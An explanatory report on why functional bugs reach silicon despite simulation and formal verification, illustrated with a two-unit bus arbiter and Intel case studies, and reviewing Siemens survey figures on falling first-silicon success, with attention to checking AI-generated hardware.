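# Functional bugs that reach silicon despite formal verification, and what they imply for AI-generated hardware

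## How a chip is checked, manufactured and corrected

A digital chip is a piece of silicon on which transistors, often billions of them, form a fixed arrangement of logic. Engineers describe that logic in source code, and a factory then turns the description into physical circuits that nobody can edit afterwards. If the description contains a logical error, called a functional bug, every copy of the chip has it. Some bugs still reach silicon even though chip makers spend a large part of each project looking for them before manufacture, using both simulation and formal verification. Formal verification is a group of methods that prove mathematically either that two descriptions of a design behave the same or that a design always has some stated property.

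The number and kinds of bugs that reach silicon despite formal verification matter more now that language models can write hardware source code, because the people who use that code need a test for whether to accept it. Formal tools are an obvious candidate. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline in which language models repair hardware code using the failures that a formal tool finds. Chips designed by people have gone through similar checks for decades, so there is a record of the bugs they missed.

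### From specification to tape-out

A project begins with a specification, a document that describes what the chip should do, mostly in ordinary language. Engineers then write the design's source code, called the RTL (register-transfer level). The RTL specifies what each register, a small store of bits, holds after each cycle of the clock, the pulse that synchronizes the chip. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) reports more than a million lines of RTL for a processor with 42 million transistors.

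A program called a synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Physical design then determines where each gate sits and how each wire runs. The result is the layout, a layer-by-layer drawing of the shapes the factory has to produce. Engineers sometimes edit the netlist by hand, for instance to fix a late bug without repeating the whole synthesis.

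At tape-out, engineers send the finished design to be manufactured. The factory makes a set of masks from the layout, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer, and uses them to print the chips. *Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) describes tape-out as final and irreversible, because engineers can change anything by editing files until then, but any later correction requires another tape-out. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) puts the whole effort for a processor with a new internal design at over 500 engineers for two to three years. Roughly half of the work before tape-out goes into architecture, RTL and function, and the rest into timing and physical design.

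### Simulation, equivalence checking and property checking

Engineers simulate a design by running its RTL as a program on ordinary computers, feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Hardware Verification* (2025) explains that the check can use a reference model, which is a separate program that computes the expected result, or a set of assertions, which are rules about the design's signals that the simulator monitors as it runs. Simulation starts as soon as there is any RTL to run and continues up to tape-out. Intel's engineers simulate each large part of a processor by itself, inside a test bench that imitates the rest of the chip, and they also simulate the full chip. Most of their inputs are random, with a bias towards situations that the engineers have listed as interesting, and they measure coverage, the share of the list that the tests have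 reached. Kaivola and colleagues acknowledge that this approach relies on the hope that tests which reach the listed situations will also reach most of the interesting ones that nobody listed.

Equivalence checking aims to prove that two descriptions of a design behave the same. The tool connects both to the same inputs, and a solver searches for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the descriptions are equivalent. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EquivFusion*, compared a dot product written in the machine-learning framework PyTorch with a netlist they had synthesised from hand-written RTL. The two agreed on every possible input when the outputs were 8 bits wide, but differed at 32 bits because of how the hardware extended the sign of intermediate values. Checking hardware against an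 algorithm in this way is useful for arithmetic blocks, but design teams routinely use equivalence checking later in the flow, to compare the RTL with the netlist. They repeat the check on the final netlist because synthesis tools have bugs and people make mistakes in manual edits. Intel's Core i7 team used equivalence checking to compare the RTL with the circuit schematics.

Property checking proves that a design satisfies a stated property whenever its stated assumptions hold. The property is typically an assertion of the kind that simulators also monitor. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) gives a small example for an addition, in which an implication sign connects the condition under which the property applies to the results that must then hold. A simulator can catch a violation only in the runs that someone tries, whereas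 a property checker searches all runs. Bounded model checking, a common technique, covers every run up to a depth of k clock cycles but yields no conclusion about anything deeper. To cover all depths, a tool can use k-induction, which proves that the property holds for the first k cycles and that any k consecutive cycles satisfying it are followed by another cycle that satisfies it. When a proof fails, the engineer gets a cycle-by-cycle trace of a run that violates the property.

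An assumption is a condition on a block's inputs that engineers take as given in a proof, such as that a neighbouring block never sends two requests at once. Proofs need assumptions because engineers normally apply property checking to the RTL of single blocks or groups of blocks, since whole processors are too large. Bentley wrote in 2001 that a proof of the entire Pentium 4 was far beyond the tools of the day. A passed check therefore shows only that the property holds as written, under the chosen assumptions.

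Chipmakers combine these checks into a gate, a set of criteria that a design must meet before they accept it. Few companies publish theirs, but OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, lists its criteria in *Hardware Development Stages*. For a block verified by simulation, every test must pass, and coverage of the code and of the planned functions must reach 100%, apart from exceptions that reviewers have waived. A block verified by property checking needs a proof of every property, reviewed assumptions and full coverage.

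### Why simulation cannot suffice

Exhaustive simulation is infeasible even for one instruction. Kaivola and colleagues give the example of a floating-point operation on two 80-bit operands, which has 2^160 possible input combinations, or about 1.5 × 10^48. A finished Core i7 running at its launch frequency of 2.66 GHz and trying a new combination every clock cycle would need more than 10^31 years to test them all. Even this underestimates the task, because a processor's behavior also depends on what it was doing just before.

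A simulator is far slower than the finished chip. Full-chip simulation of the Core i7 ran at two to three clock cycles per second, so a single simulator would need between 28 and 42 years to reproduce one second of the real processor's work. Makers run many simulators in parallel, but this does not close the gap. By tape-out, the Pentium 4 team had a pool of several thousand computers, kept it at over 90% of capacity, and simulated 5 to 6 billion cycles a week. The total came to 2.384 × 10^11 cycles, which a processor running at 1 GHz completes in 238 seconds. The first customer to switch on a Pentium 4 therefore ran more cycles within minutes than the team had simulated in total. (Bentley equates the total to two minutes, rather than nearly four, which seems to be a slip.)

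Well-chosen tests make up for some of this, since a simulated cycle that provokes a rare situation is more useful than many ordinary ones, but engineers have to know which situations to provoke. The Pentium 4 team tracked almost 2.5 million conditions inside the processor's units and reached nearly 90% of them by tape-out. Of more than 250,000 conditions that involved several units at once, it reached 75%. The team was surprised to find that its main suite of tests exercised less than 10% of the possible paths through the microcode, the processor's built-in low-level programs. The test writers had set up memory to avoid certain time-consuming events, an understandable choice when simulation runs at 3 Hz, so the tests never exercised the logic for those events. Changing the tests exposed several more bugs in that logic.

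### First samples, post-silicon validation and production release

After tape-out, the factory delivers a small batch of samples, and engineers begin post-silicon validation, which means testing these samples before production release. Mitra, Seshia and Nicolici (2010) consider it nearly impossible to find and fix every bug before manufacture, and chipmakers plan accordingly. According to Kaivola and colleagues, the earlier checks aim to make the design good enough for work on the samples to proceed. Typically, the first samples can start an operating system and run some real software, and the design needs another 9 to 12 months of work before it is fit for production.

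Speed is the great advantage of a sample, and the price is that engineers can see very little of what goes on inside it. Mishra, Morad, Ziv and colleagues (2017), in *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era*, compare the platforms on which a design can run:

| Platform | Speed | Internal signals that engineers can observe |
|---|---|---|
| RTL simulator | About a billion times slower than the chip | Virtually all |
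| Emulator or FPGA (reconfigurable hardware that imitates the design) | 100 to 1,000 times faster than the simulator | Hundreds to a few thousand |
| Manufactured sample | Full speed | About a hundred |

Getting a sample to power on reliably can take from a few days to a week. The engineers then run random tests, tests of particular features and ordinary software. When something fails, they have to find where the error arose, which usually takes the most work. *E-QED* (Singh, Barrett and Mitra, 2017) reports that a difficult bug may become visible only millions or even billions of clock cycles after it is triggered, and that tracking down a single one can take weeks or months.

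Some bugs found at this stage can be patched in software or in firmware, the low-level software that comes with the chip. Others need a respin, a further manufacturing round with changed masks, because the existing silicon is not fit for production. Hu and Ash estimate that a respin takes up to two months and costs upward of $5 million to $7 million, depending on the manufacturing process. It costs less if the correction changes only the metal layers, which hold the wiring, because the other masks can be reused. This stage ends with production release, the decision to start making the chip in volume. The Pentium 4 taped out in December 1999, its first packaged parts arrived in January 2000, and Intel cleared it for production in October. Bentley says those ten months were a company record for a new processor design of that family.

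OpenTitan went through the same steps mostly in public. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) announced that the RTL was complete and that a small batch of engineering samples would come before any volume production. The project then changed the design and prepared a separate production tape-out. The release notes from lowRISC, which hosts the code, list architectural changes to save chip area among the major differences from the earlier version. A second tape-out is therefore not by itself evidence of a bug, because some projects plan one from the start and use it to improve things that already worked.

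### Functional bugs, electrical faults and manufacturing defects

Chips also fail because of manufacturing defects, which are damage or flaws in individual chips, not errors in the design's logic. A chip can be defective while its neighbour on the same wafer may be sound, so manufacturers test every chip that comes off the production line. *Postsilicon Verification* (Yang, 2010) distinguishes this testing from validation of the design and validation of the first samples.

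In an electrical fault, the logic is correct, but the physical circuit does not always carry it out. Singh and colleagues attribute these faults to interference between neighbouring wires, noise in the power supply, heat, and variation in the manufacturing process. A fault may appear only at certain voltages, temperatures or clock speeds, and lowering the clock speed sometimes removes it. Checks before manufacture generally cannot detect these faults, because simulations and proofs work from the RTL, which describes ones, zeros and clock cycles but not voltages or temperatures. A respin for an electrical fault is therefore not evidence that formal verification of the logic failed, and only functional bugs bear on that question.

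### Two ways to escape

A functional bug has escaped past tape-out if the checks before manufacture miss it. If engineers then find it in the samples, fixing it takes time and money, and possibly a respin, but the bug does not reach customers. For example, three bugs in the part of the Core i7 that Kaivola and colleagues had formally verified reached silicon, and Intel fixed them before production. A bug that engineers also miss in the samples escapes past production release and reaches users. The maker may then publish it as an erratum, often with a workaround. Mishra and colleagues point out that a patch at this stage is possible only if the designers built enough configurability into the chip, and that time is short because attackers may be able to exploit the bug. If no workaround is adequate, the remaining option is a recall. Bentley gives the example of the division error (FDIV) in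 Intel's original Pentium, which led to a recall in 1994.

The share of projects that need a respin is a rough measure of escapes past tape-out. Siemens, which sponsors the main industry survey on the subject, attributes much of the recent fall in first-silicon success (reaching production without a respin) to bugs that are missed before manufacture and found in the laboratory. The measure is rough because some respins have electrical causes, and because engineers can patch some escaped bugs in firmware without a respin.

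A respin rate does not directly show how many bugs escape past production release. A project with two respins may end with a chip that has very few bugs, because the samples exposed so many. Another project may go straight to production because its engineers overlooked a bug in the samples, and it will count as a first-silicon success until users find the bug. When a chip works well in the field, the checks before manufacture are not the only reason, since by then the chip has also been through months of testing at full speed.

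## What a passed equivalence or property check leaves open

A passed property check shows that a set of properties P holds in every run of a design model M in which a set of assumptions A holds. Logicians write this as M, A ⊨ P. Engineers wrote the model, the assumptions and the properties, though the model is usually compiled from their RTL. *FVEval* (2024), a benchmark of language models on formal verification tasks, counts both A and P as the specification.

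Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, give the exact condition for a failure. With s₀, s₁ and so on for the states of the circuit in successive clock cycles, the check fails if a solver can satisfy this formula for some number of cycles n:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ A(s₀) ∧ … ∧ A(sₙ) ∧ ¬P(sₙ)

A counterexample is a run that begins in a legal starting state, follows the circuit's logic at each step and ends in a violation of the property. It must also satisfy the assumptions in every cycle, so a run that breaks an assumption even once does not count.

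Equivalence checking establishes that M and a reference R produce the same outputs for every input sequence the assumptions allow, but not that R is correct. When engineers compare a netlist with the RTL, the RTL is the reference, so a matching netlist inherits every functional bug in the RTL. Seger (2015), in *Formal Hardware Verification*, reported that Intel ran 100% of a design through equivalence checking before tape-out. The first Core i7 silicon had functional bugs despite this kind of check.

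### An arbiter that passes both checks

An arbiter controls which of several units may use a shared resource. Suppose an arbiter serves two units on a single bus. Unit 0 requests the bus with the signal r0 and unit 1 with r1, and the arbiter grants these requests with g0 and g1. Only one unit may drive the bus at a time, so the engineers write the property that g0 and g1 are never both 1. The designer has mistakenly connected each grant directly to its request, so g0 = r0 and g1 = r1. This arbiter has no memory, so the four combinations of r0 and r1 cover everything it can do.

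| r0 | r1 | g0 | g1 | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | holds |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | holds |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fails |

The property check fails and returns the last row as a counterexample. An engineer believes that the two units never send requests in the same cycle and adds this as an assumption. *Industrial Strength Formal Using Abstractions* (2016) explains that "assume property" in SystemVerilog, a common language for such properties, forces the tool to treat the stated input behaviour as true at all times. The tool therefore excludes the last row from its search, and the check passes. Since the grants are copies of the requests, the theorem now amounts to "if the requests never coincide, the requests never coincide". In the finished chip, the requests sometimes do coincide, so both units drive the bus and corrupt each other's data.

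Synthesis turns this RTL into a netlist with two direct connections, from r0 to g0 and from r1 to g1. The netlist and the RTL give the same grants in all four cases, so the equivalence checker reports equivalence without needing the assumption. If someone had repaired the netlist by hand, using g1 = r1 ∧ ¬r0 to give unit 0 priority, the checker would have reported a mismatch in the last row and the correct netlist would have failed the check. If the engineers also add the assumption to the equivalence check, both netlists pass.

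What everyone wants to conclude from these checks is that the chip does what it should. Getting there from M, A ⊨ P takes five further premises, and a bug can pass wherever one of them is false:

1. The properties are correct, and together they cover everything the design should do.
2. The assumptions hold in the real chip.
3. The check covered all of the logic, and runs of every length.
4. Blocks that each meet their own specification also work together.
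5. The silicon behaves like the model.

### Missing and wrong properties

The arbiter's property forbids two grants at once but does not require any grant. An arbiter that holds g0 and g1 at 0 forever satisfies it without any assumption, and a chip with this arbiter would hang at the first bus access. The engineers also need a second property, that every request eventually receives a grant. The repaired arbiter, which gives unit 0 priority, violates this second property if unit 0 sends a request every cycle, because unit 1 then waits forever. Whether this is a bug depends on the specification, which may not settle the question if it is written in ordinary language.

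At Intel, Kaivola and colleagues wrote formal specifications for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the elementary operations inside the Core i7. Their largest systematic problem was working out the "don't-care" cases, in which any result is acceptable. The architecture manual might leave a result undefined even though compatibility with older processors required a specific one. One bug that reached Core i7 silicon was in a condition that the formal specification had wrongly treated as don't-care.

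In a dissertation on module verification, Bao calls a set of properties complete if it describes every functional behaviour of the design. *A Coverage-Driven Formal Methodology* makes the promise of exhaustive coverage conditional on exactly this. Engineers approach it by reviewing the properties against the specification, and by measuring how much of the design the properties constrain. Parmar, Singleton and Jacob, in *The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification*, describe three such measures, which their employer Synopsys supports in its tools:

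- The cone of influence of a property is all the logic with a path of connections to it. Logic outside every cone has certainly escaped the check.
- The formal core is the smaller part of the cone that the proof actually used.
- Fault injection puts artificial bugs into the design one at a time, to see whether at least one property fails.

Their example is a counter that tracks how full a queue is, with the property that the count stays the same when nothing enters or leaves. The counter is in that property's formal core, but the proof would still pass if someone swapped its plus and minus signs. Only fault injection exposes this gap in the checking. It also exposes one in the arbiter, where the original property still holds with g0 tied to 0, which shows that no property in the engineers' list requires a grant.

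All three measures start from logic that exists. If the specification requires unit 0 to release the bus after 16 cycles and the designer forgot to build this, the measures can't detect the omission, because there is no gate to check against a cone and no line in which to plant a fault. Review against the specification can catch it, but not reliably when the RTL and the property are based on the same misunderstanding. The Core i7 team had a case in which both carried over the same outdated material from an earlier project. A reference model by a separate author gives some protection, and Kaivola and colleagues were looking for ways to tie their formal specifications to the C++ models that the simulation engineers used. However, two authors who work from the same ambiguous sentence can still make the same mistake.

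### Assumptions that do not hold in the chip

Engineers add most assumptions in response to failed proofs. Designers optimize a block using their knowledge of how the rest of the chip will use it, often until the code is what Kaivola and colleagues call "almost wrong". A proof over unrestricted inputs then fails on inputs that can never occur. Kaivola and colleagues routinely added the missing assumptions until the proof succeeded or they found a real design error. Cohen, Gordon and colleagues, also from Intel, note in *Designers Work Less with Quality Formal Equivalence Checking* that a failed property usually indicates a missing assumption, not a bug. The engineer who excused the arbiter's counterexample therefore did what is right in most cases.

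As Parmar and colleagues explain, assumptions that are too weak let in illegal inputs and produce false alarms, which engineers investigate and trace to their cause. Assumptions that are too strong exclude legal inputs, and then properties pass that should fail, so nobody has a reason to investigate. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. No run satisfies them all, so the formula above has no solution for any P, and every property passes, even an absurd one. Engineers call such a proof vacuous. A small slip can cause this, such as the single wrong implication symbol that *AutoSVA* (2021) describes in an assumption about a processor's load-store unit. Siemens' *How Good Properties Can be Over-constrained and How to Fix It* warns that once constraints run into the hundreds, one engineer may be unable to picture how they overlap. The textbook chapter *Formal verification's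 greatest bloopers* (O'Reilly) lists vacuity and misunderstood assumptions among the reasons real "formally proven" designs have contained errors.

*The Process and Proof for Formal Sign-off* (Aggarwal, 2022) recommends reviewing the constraints with the designer and then testing them in three ways. One is to turn each assumption into a checker that runs during simulation. Intel first did this by hand on the Pentium 4 and later automated it. On the Core i7, the checkers ran alongside full-chip simulation and led to many corrections to the assumptions. For the arbiter, the checker would flag any simulated test in which r0 and r1 coincided.

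Such a checker can catch a bug only if a test triggers it. Suppose the requests coincide once in 10^12 cycles on average, in both simulation and ordinary use. The entire simulation effort for the Pentium 4, 2.384 × 10^11 cycles, would then have a 79% chance (e^−0.24) of missing the coincidence. A chip running at 1 GHz would encounter it about every 17 minutes.

Another way to test an assumption is to prove it from the logic that drives the inputs. The industry site SemiWiki describes a setup in which every assumption on a block's inputs becomes an assertion at the next level of integration. The hardware blog ZipCPU (2018) shows this with a toy design called Skynet, which was proved harmless only because of an assumption. The proof correctly failed once the assumptions became assertions in the surrounding design. The arbiter's assumption would fail in the same way if the units driving it could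 send requests at the same time.

This method can produce circular arguments. Suppose one engineer proves that the grants never coincide if the requests never do, and another proves the converse. A clock cycle in which both requests and both grants are 1 violates neither statement, so the two proofs together don't rule it out. The reasoning is sound if at least one proof relies only on what the other guarantees for earlier cycles, because induction from the first cycle then covers all later ones.

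The chains of assumptions can also grow long. Cohen and colleagues examined four blocks of a large Intel microprocessor, where equivalence checking required proving 50 to 86 properties per block. The proofs initially used between 10,431 and 31,101 assumptions per block. An algorithm that removes unnecessary assumptions cut this to about a twentieth, which still leaves hundreds. Each remaining assumption needs its own proof, and in one Intel processor project, a single overlooked failure resulted in dead first silicon. Once the chain reaches the chip's pins or the software, there is no further logic from which to prove the assumptions.

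Aggarwal's remaining test uses coverage analysis to look for parts of the design that no run can reach under the assumptions. Parmar and colleagues suggest running this analysis with and without the constraints and comparing the results. The broken arbiter passes this test. Under the false assumption, both of its lines remain active and each grant still takes the values 0 and 1, so measures derived from the code show nothing unusual. To discover that the assumption has excluded the case where r0 and r1 are both 1, an engineer has to check explicitly whether it can occur, and someone still has to know that the case is legal.

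### Logic and cycles outside the check

Suppose the designer repairs the arbiter and then adds an 8-bit counter so that unit 1 cannot wait forever. The counter records how long unit 1 has waited, and when it reaches 255 the arbiter sets g1 to 1. The designer forgets to set g0 to 0 at the same time. A bounded check to a depth of 100 cycles finds no violation, because a violation can occur only after unit 1 has waited at least 255 cycles.

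Formal tools often stop before completing a proof. Singhal (2025), in *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design*, lists three possible outcomes of a check: verified, a counterexample, or inconclusive at a depth of N cycles. An n-bit counter needs 2^n − 1 cycles to reach its maximum, which is more than four billion for a 32-bit counter, and runtime typically rises steeply with depth. Engineers therefore estimate a required proof depth, the depth at which they believe a bounded proof will miss no bug. They base it on the design's latency, the depth at which interesting situations become reachable, and the depths of earlier failures. The estimate can be wrong. Parmar and colleagues describe a processor block that its team had accepted at a depth of 15 cycles before properties failed at depths of 16 to 20.

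The better remedy is to shorten the path to the deep states. Engineers replace part of the design with an abstraction, a simpler model that allows everything the original can do and more. If the property holds for this larger set of behaviours, it holds for the original. In the arbiter, a signal that can indicate a count of 255 in any cycle could replace the counter, and the double grant would appear almost immediately. Singhal applies this to a block that hands out 256 numbered tags from a list, which takes 256 cycles to empty. He replaces the block with a two-state model that tracks only whether one chosen tag is in the block or out. The proof of the surrounding design assumes certain properties of the tag block's outputs, which must be proved separately on that block. An abstraction that is too coarse causes false alarms, and an engineer who suppresses them with further constraints again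 risks excluding real behaviour.

Logic can also escape verification because its proof isn't finished in time. The Core i7 team had not completed all of its proofs at tape-out, and one of the bugs that reached silicon was in logic still waiting to be verified. Cone-of-influence analysis reveals logic that has no property attached, but unfinished proofs have to be handled at the gate, either as failures or as explicitly recorded exceptions.

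### Correct blocks with a wrong protocol between them

Assume now that the arbiter is correct, that engineers have proved every property to unlimited depth, and that every assumption holds. Unit 0 is specified to drive the bus in the cycle after its grant, and unit 1 in the same cycle as its grant. If the arbiter grants the bus to unit 0 in cycle 1 and to unit 1 in cycle 2, both units drive the bus in cycle 2, even though each follows its own specification. The error is in the protocol, the agreed rules by which the blocks exchange signals, so no check on a single block can find it.

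In one Core i7 bug, the execution cluster, which carries out the microinstructions, correctly implemented its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself produced the wrong result.

The countermeasure is to state a requirement for the whole chip, in this case that at most one unit drives the bus in any cycle, and to derive it from what the blocks guarantee. For the two units the derivation fails, which exposes the conflict, because the guarantee about grants does not imply the requirement about the bus. Engineers can also write and check a small model of the protocol before any RTL exists, and Seger mentions early exploration of the architecture as a growing use of model checking at Intel. That proof covers only the model, so engineers must also show that the RTL follows it. Seger described formal verification at higher levels of abstraction, and of hardware mixed with software,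 as a major research problem. Full-chip simulation runs the real blocks together, but at a few cycles per second.

### Where the silicon differs from the model

In the repaired arbiter, r0 influences both outputs because g0 = r0 and g1 = r1 ∧ ¬r0. Suppose unit 0 runs on a different clock and the arbiter stores r0 in two registers, one for each output. In M, both registers receive the same value in every cycle, so the proof that the grants never coincide is valid. In the silicon, r0 can change just as the registers sample it. The register for g0 may then capture a 1 while the register for g1 captures a 0, and if unit 1 is also requesting the bus, both grants become 1. Omitting the circuit that should synchronize r0 before the arbiter uses it is a design error, although the failure depends on timing and can look like an electrical fault. The tool vendor Real Intent (2016) gives the example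 of a networking processor of more than 250 million gates with complex interactions between clock domains, many separate resets and several asynchronous interfaces, and warns of insidious bugs that teams find late.

The model and the silicon can also start in different states. Designers leave some registers without a reset to save area and delay, and these power up unpredictably as 0 or 1, which engineers write as X (unknown). A property checker can try both values, but if engineers start the proof with every register at 0, it covers only one of the silicon's many possible starting states. Power switching creates a similar mismatch, because the request wire from a switched-off unit may carry no valid value, whereas in ordinary RTL it is always 0 or 1.

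Chipmakers use separate tools to check timing, signals that cross between clocks, and power states. Each tool has its own simplified model and, usually, its own list of exceptions that engineers have granted. Digital proofs don't cover analog circuits, such as those that generate the clock. Post-silicon validation is the only stage that doesn't need a model of the chip, because it tests the chip itself. Kaivola and colleagues call it the ultimate reality check, since the real circuit may behave differently from its logical description.

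### Errors in the proof tool

The tool itself can also be wrong. A faulty solver could report the arbiter's property as proved with no assumption at all, and errors of this sort have been documented. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial equivalence checkers that compare hardware with a specification in SystemC, an extension of C++. They generated random programs without inputs, so that each had one constant result, and used the checkers to compare each program with hardware that outputs that constant. They found 16 distinct bugs. Nine were unsound, meaning that the checker reported equivalence where there was none, and each of the three products had at least two of these. The vendors had confirmed 12 of the 16, including seven of the unsound ones. In one case, the checker certified a program that evaluated to 0x0100 as equivalent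 to hardware that outputs 0xFF00.

These were short artificial programs, and the checkers compared hardware with software, not RTL with a netlist. Pardalos and colleagues do not report any chip failure caused by such a bug. Kaivola and colleagues traced every bug that their formal effort missed to a wrong specification or unfinished work. Tool errors therefore look like a minor source of escapes compared with the other five. However, a false "equivalent" result is hard to notice because engineers seldom investigate a check that passes.

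A good remedy is for the checker to output a certificate, which a small independent program then verifies. Froleyks and colleagues describe a format in which the certificate for a property that holds is a second circuit with a stronger property. Verifying it takes five simple solver queries and one structural check. The Hardware Model Checking Competition, in which mostly academic tools compete, made certificates mandatory in 2024. For the winner, verifying the certificates for all 248 problems it had solved added 34% to the running time. According to the competition's results page, *HWMCC’24* (2024), one of the medal winners had reported its verdicts inconsistently, which shows that the need was real. A certificate covers M, A and P exactly as the engineers wrote them, including the assumptions, so the broken arbiter could obtain a valid one.

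## Respin and escape rates in the industry surveys

The main source of figures on respins is a series of surveys that began with two studies by Collett International Research in 2002 and 2004. Wilson Research Group has run surveys on the same model since 2007, first for Mentor Graphics, a maker of chip design software, and now for Siemens, which bought Mentor. According to Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), Siemens designs the questions and analyses the answers, and Wilson Research Group conducts the survey.

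Survey participants work on either IC/ASIC or FPGA projects. IC/ASIC projects (integrated circuits and application-specific integrated circuits) produce chips with fixed logic, which go through tape-out. FPGA projects configure the logic of a chip that someone else has already manufactured. Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification at Siemens, presents the results. His *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2020) lists hardware designers, verification engineers, system architects, software engineers and managers among the participants. They answer questions about the size and content of their design, the number of engineers, the time spent on verification, the schedule, and the number of manufacturing rounds before production.

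Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits when chipmakers worry about bugs. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports a Siemens executive's alarm at the 2024 result alongside the company's new suite of verification tools. In a blog post, Foster gives the difficulty of first-silicon success as the reason Siemens is investing in one of its products. Siemens took some precautions against bias, leaving its own customer list out of the 2024 survey, and Foster described the 2020 edition as double-blind. But Siemens and Mentor had the same commercial interest during the years when they published steady figures, so it does not explain why the figures began to fall when they did.

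### First-silicon success from 2010 to 2026

The survey counts each manufacturing round as a spin, including the first, so a project with three spins has had two respins. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) puts first-silicon success at about 30% over the preceding twenty years. Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* gives 30% to 33% for the surveys from 2010 to 2020, apart from a dip in 2018. The figures since then are much lower.

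| Edition | Participants (IC/ASIC and FPGA) | First-silicon success (IC/ASIC) | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | up to 1,886 | 30–33% | Industry lists |
| 2018 | 1,205 | 26% | Industry lists |
| 2020 | 1,492 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 980 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 597 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 604 | 5% | Sample provider |

The participant numbers up to 2020 come from Foster's slides, and the 2022 number comes from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects and 284 on FPGA projects, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

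Less is public about how many spins the other projects needed. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) states only that the overwhelming majority of respondents reported several spins. For 2024, Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, as saying that 50% "do a second round". If he meant that half of all projects needed exactly two spins, about 36% needed three or more, but the remark is too imprecise to rely on.

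### Schedules and effort

The share of IC/ASIC projects that finished behind their original schedule hardly changed between 2012 and 2022. It was 67% in 2012, and Siemens said at the time that it had not changed for more than five years. It was then 69% in 2016, 68% in 2020 and 66% in 2022, before rising to 75% in 2024. For 2026, Siemens says in its summary that most projects were late.

In 2022, 76% of projects needed at least one respin but only 66% were late, so at least 10% had a respin and still finished on time. For 2024, the minimum is about 11%. Some of these teams presumably allowed time for a respin in their schedule, and others may have counted the design as complete at tape-out, before they knew whether it would need one.

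Verification effort grew substantially while first-silicon success remained stable. The average IC/ASIC project's peak number of verification engineers rose from 4.8 in 2007 to 11.4 in 2020, while the number of design engineers rose only from 7.8 to 10.3. Design engineers also spent 47% of their time on verification in 2020. Designs grew too, so the extra engineers may have prevented a decline in first-silicon success, but they did not reduce the share of projects that needed a respin.

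Verification took up an average of 57% of IC/ASIC project time in 2014, 54% in 2016, 53% in 2018 and 56% in 2020. Siemens reports 49% for 2026. On FPGA projects, the share rose from 46% in 2014 to 51% in 2020 and was again 51% in 2026. The lower IC/ASIC figure for 2026 is weak evidence of a real decline, because the recruitment of participants has changed since 2020 and, as Siemens' *Part 6* warned about the 2012 survey, there is no simple answer to how much effort a project spends on verification. Still, the figures don't suggest that teams responded to the extra respins by spending a larger share of project time on verification.

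The average project in the survey is also much smaller than the Core i7 project, with a team of about 22 engineers rather than 500 or more. A third of the IC/ASIC designs in the 2020 survey had fewer than a million logic gates. The first-silicon success rate gives a small sensor chip the same weight as a server processor.

### Bugs in production FPGAs

FPGA teams have no tape-out and so no respins. In the survey they instead report how many non-trivial bugs escaped into production on their previous project. This count is the only figure in the series that directly measures escapes past production release.

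In 2020, 83% of FPGA projects had at least one non-trivial bug escape. The share was 87% in Siemens' *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), and 60% of projects that year had two or more. In 2026, 98% of the FPGA participants who answered the question reported at least one. If all 284 participants answered, about six reported none.

These bugs got past every stage of checking, but the stages are weaker than those for ASICs, so the escape rate is not necessarily worse news than the respin rate. Siemens' 2024 report explains that many FPGA teams do only minimal verification before they try the design in the laboratory, a strategy that worked for simpler devices. They can work this way because they can correct an FPGA by loading a new configuration, whereas an ASIC team would have to pay for new masks. But Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, an article by another tool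 vendor, notes that in markets such as aerospace a correction can require the whole system to be validated again.

The FPGA figure therefore reflects designs in which an escaped bug usually has minor consequences. It can't be applied to ASICs, and it is very weak evidence about formal verification, because many of these designs may not have been formally verified. It is more relevant to AI-generated hardware, much of which people could try out on FPGAs first. If they check less because they can fix bugs later, they can expect similar results.

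### The change of recruitment in 2024

Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that from 2007 to 2022 participants came from industry lists, including the membership of Verification Academy, Siemens' training site. Since 2024 they have come from a sample provider, a company that supplies survey participants, and must have relevant experience and responsibilities in the industry. Siemens kept the wording of recurring questions the same but warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent measurements of the same population.

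(The two trend reports that Siemens published in 2024 still describe a random sample from several acquired industry lists. The later document contradicts this, and since its purpose is to explain the change, it is probably the one to believe.)

The fall from 24% in 2022 to 14.4% in 2024 is therefore the least reliable change in the table. Siemens believes the new method brought in more people responsible for whole systems. They may count respins that block-level engineers never hear about because they have moved on to the next project by the time the silicon samples arrive. The regional mix also changed. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that participants from India fell from 24% of the sample in 2020 to 11% in 2024. Some questions in the 2024 survey also had high nonresponse, which would distort the results if people who skipped a question had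 different experiences from those who answered it.

The remaining comparisons are between surveys that used the same method. First-silicon success fell from 32% to 24% between 2020 and 2022, before the method changed. That drop alone is weak evidence that verification got worse, because the rate had risen from 26% to 32% between 2018 and 2020, when nobody claimed that verification had suddenly improved. If 55% of participants worked on IC/ASIC projects in 2018, as in 2020, a difference of more than 4.6 points would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The six-point rise therefore suggests that the makeup of the sample was already shifting between editions.

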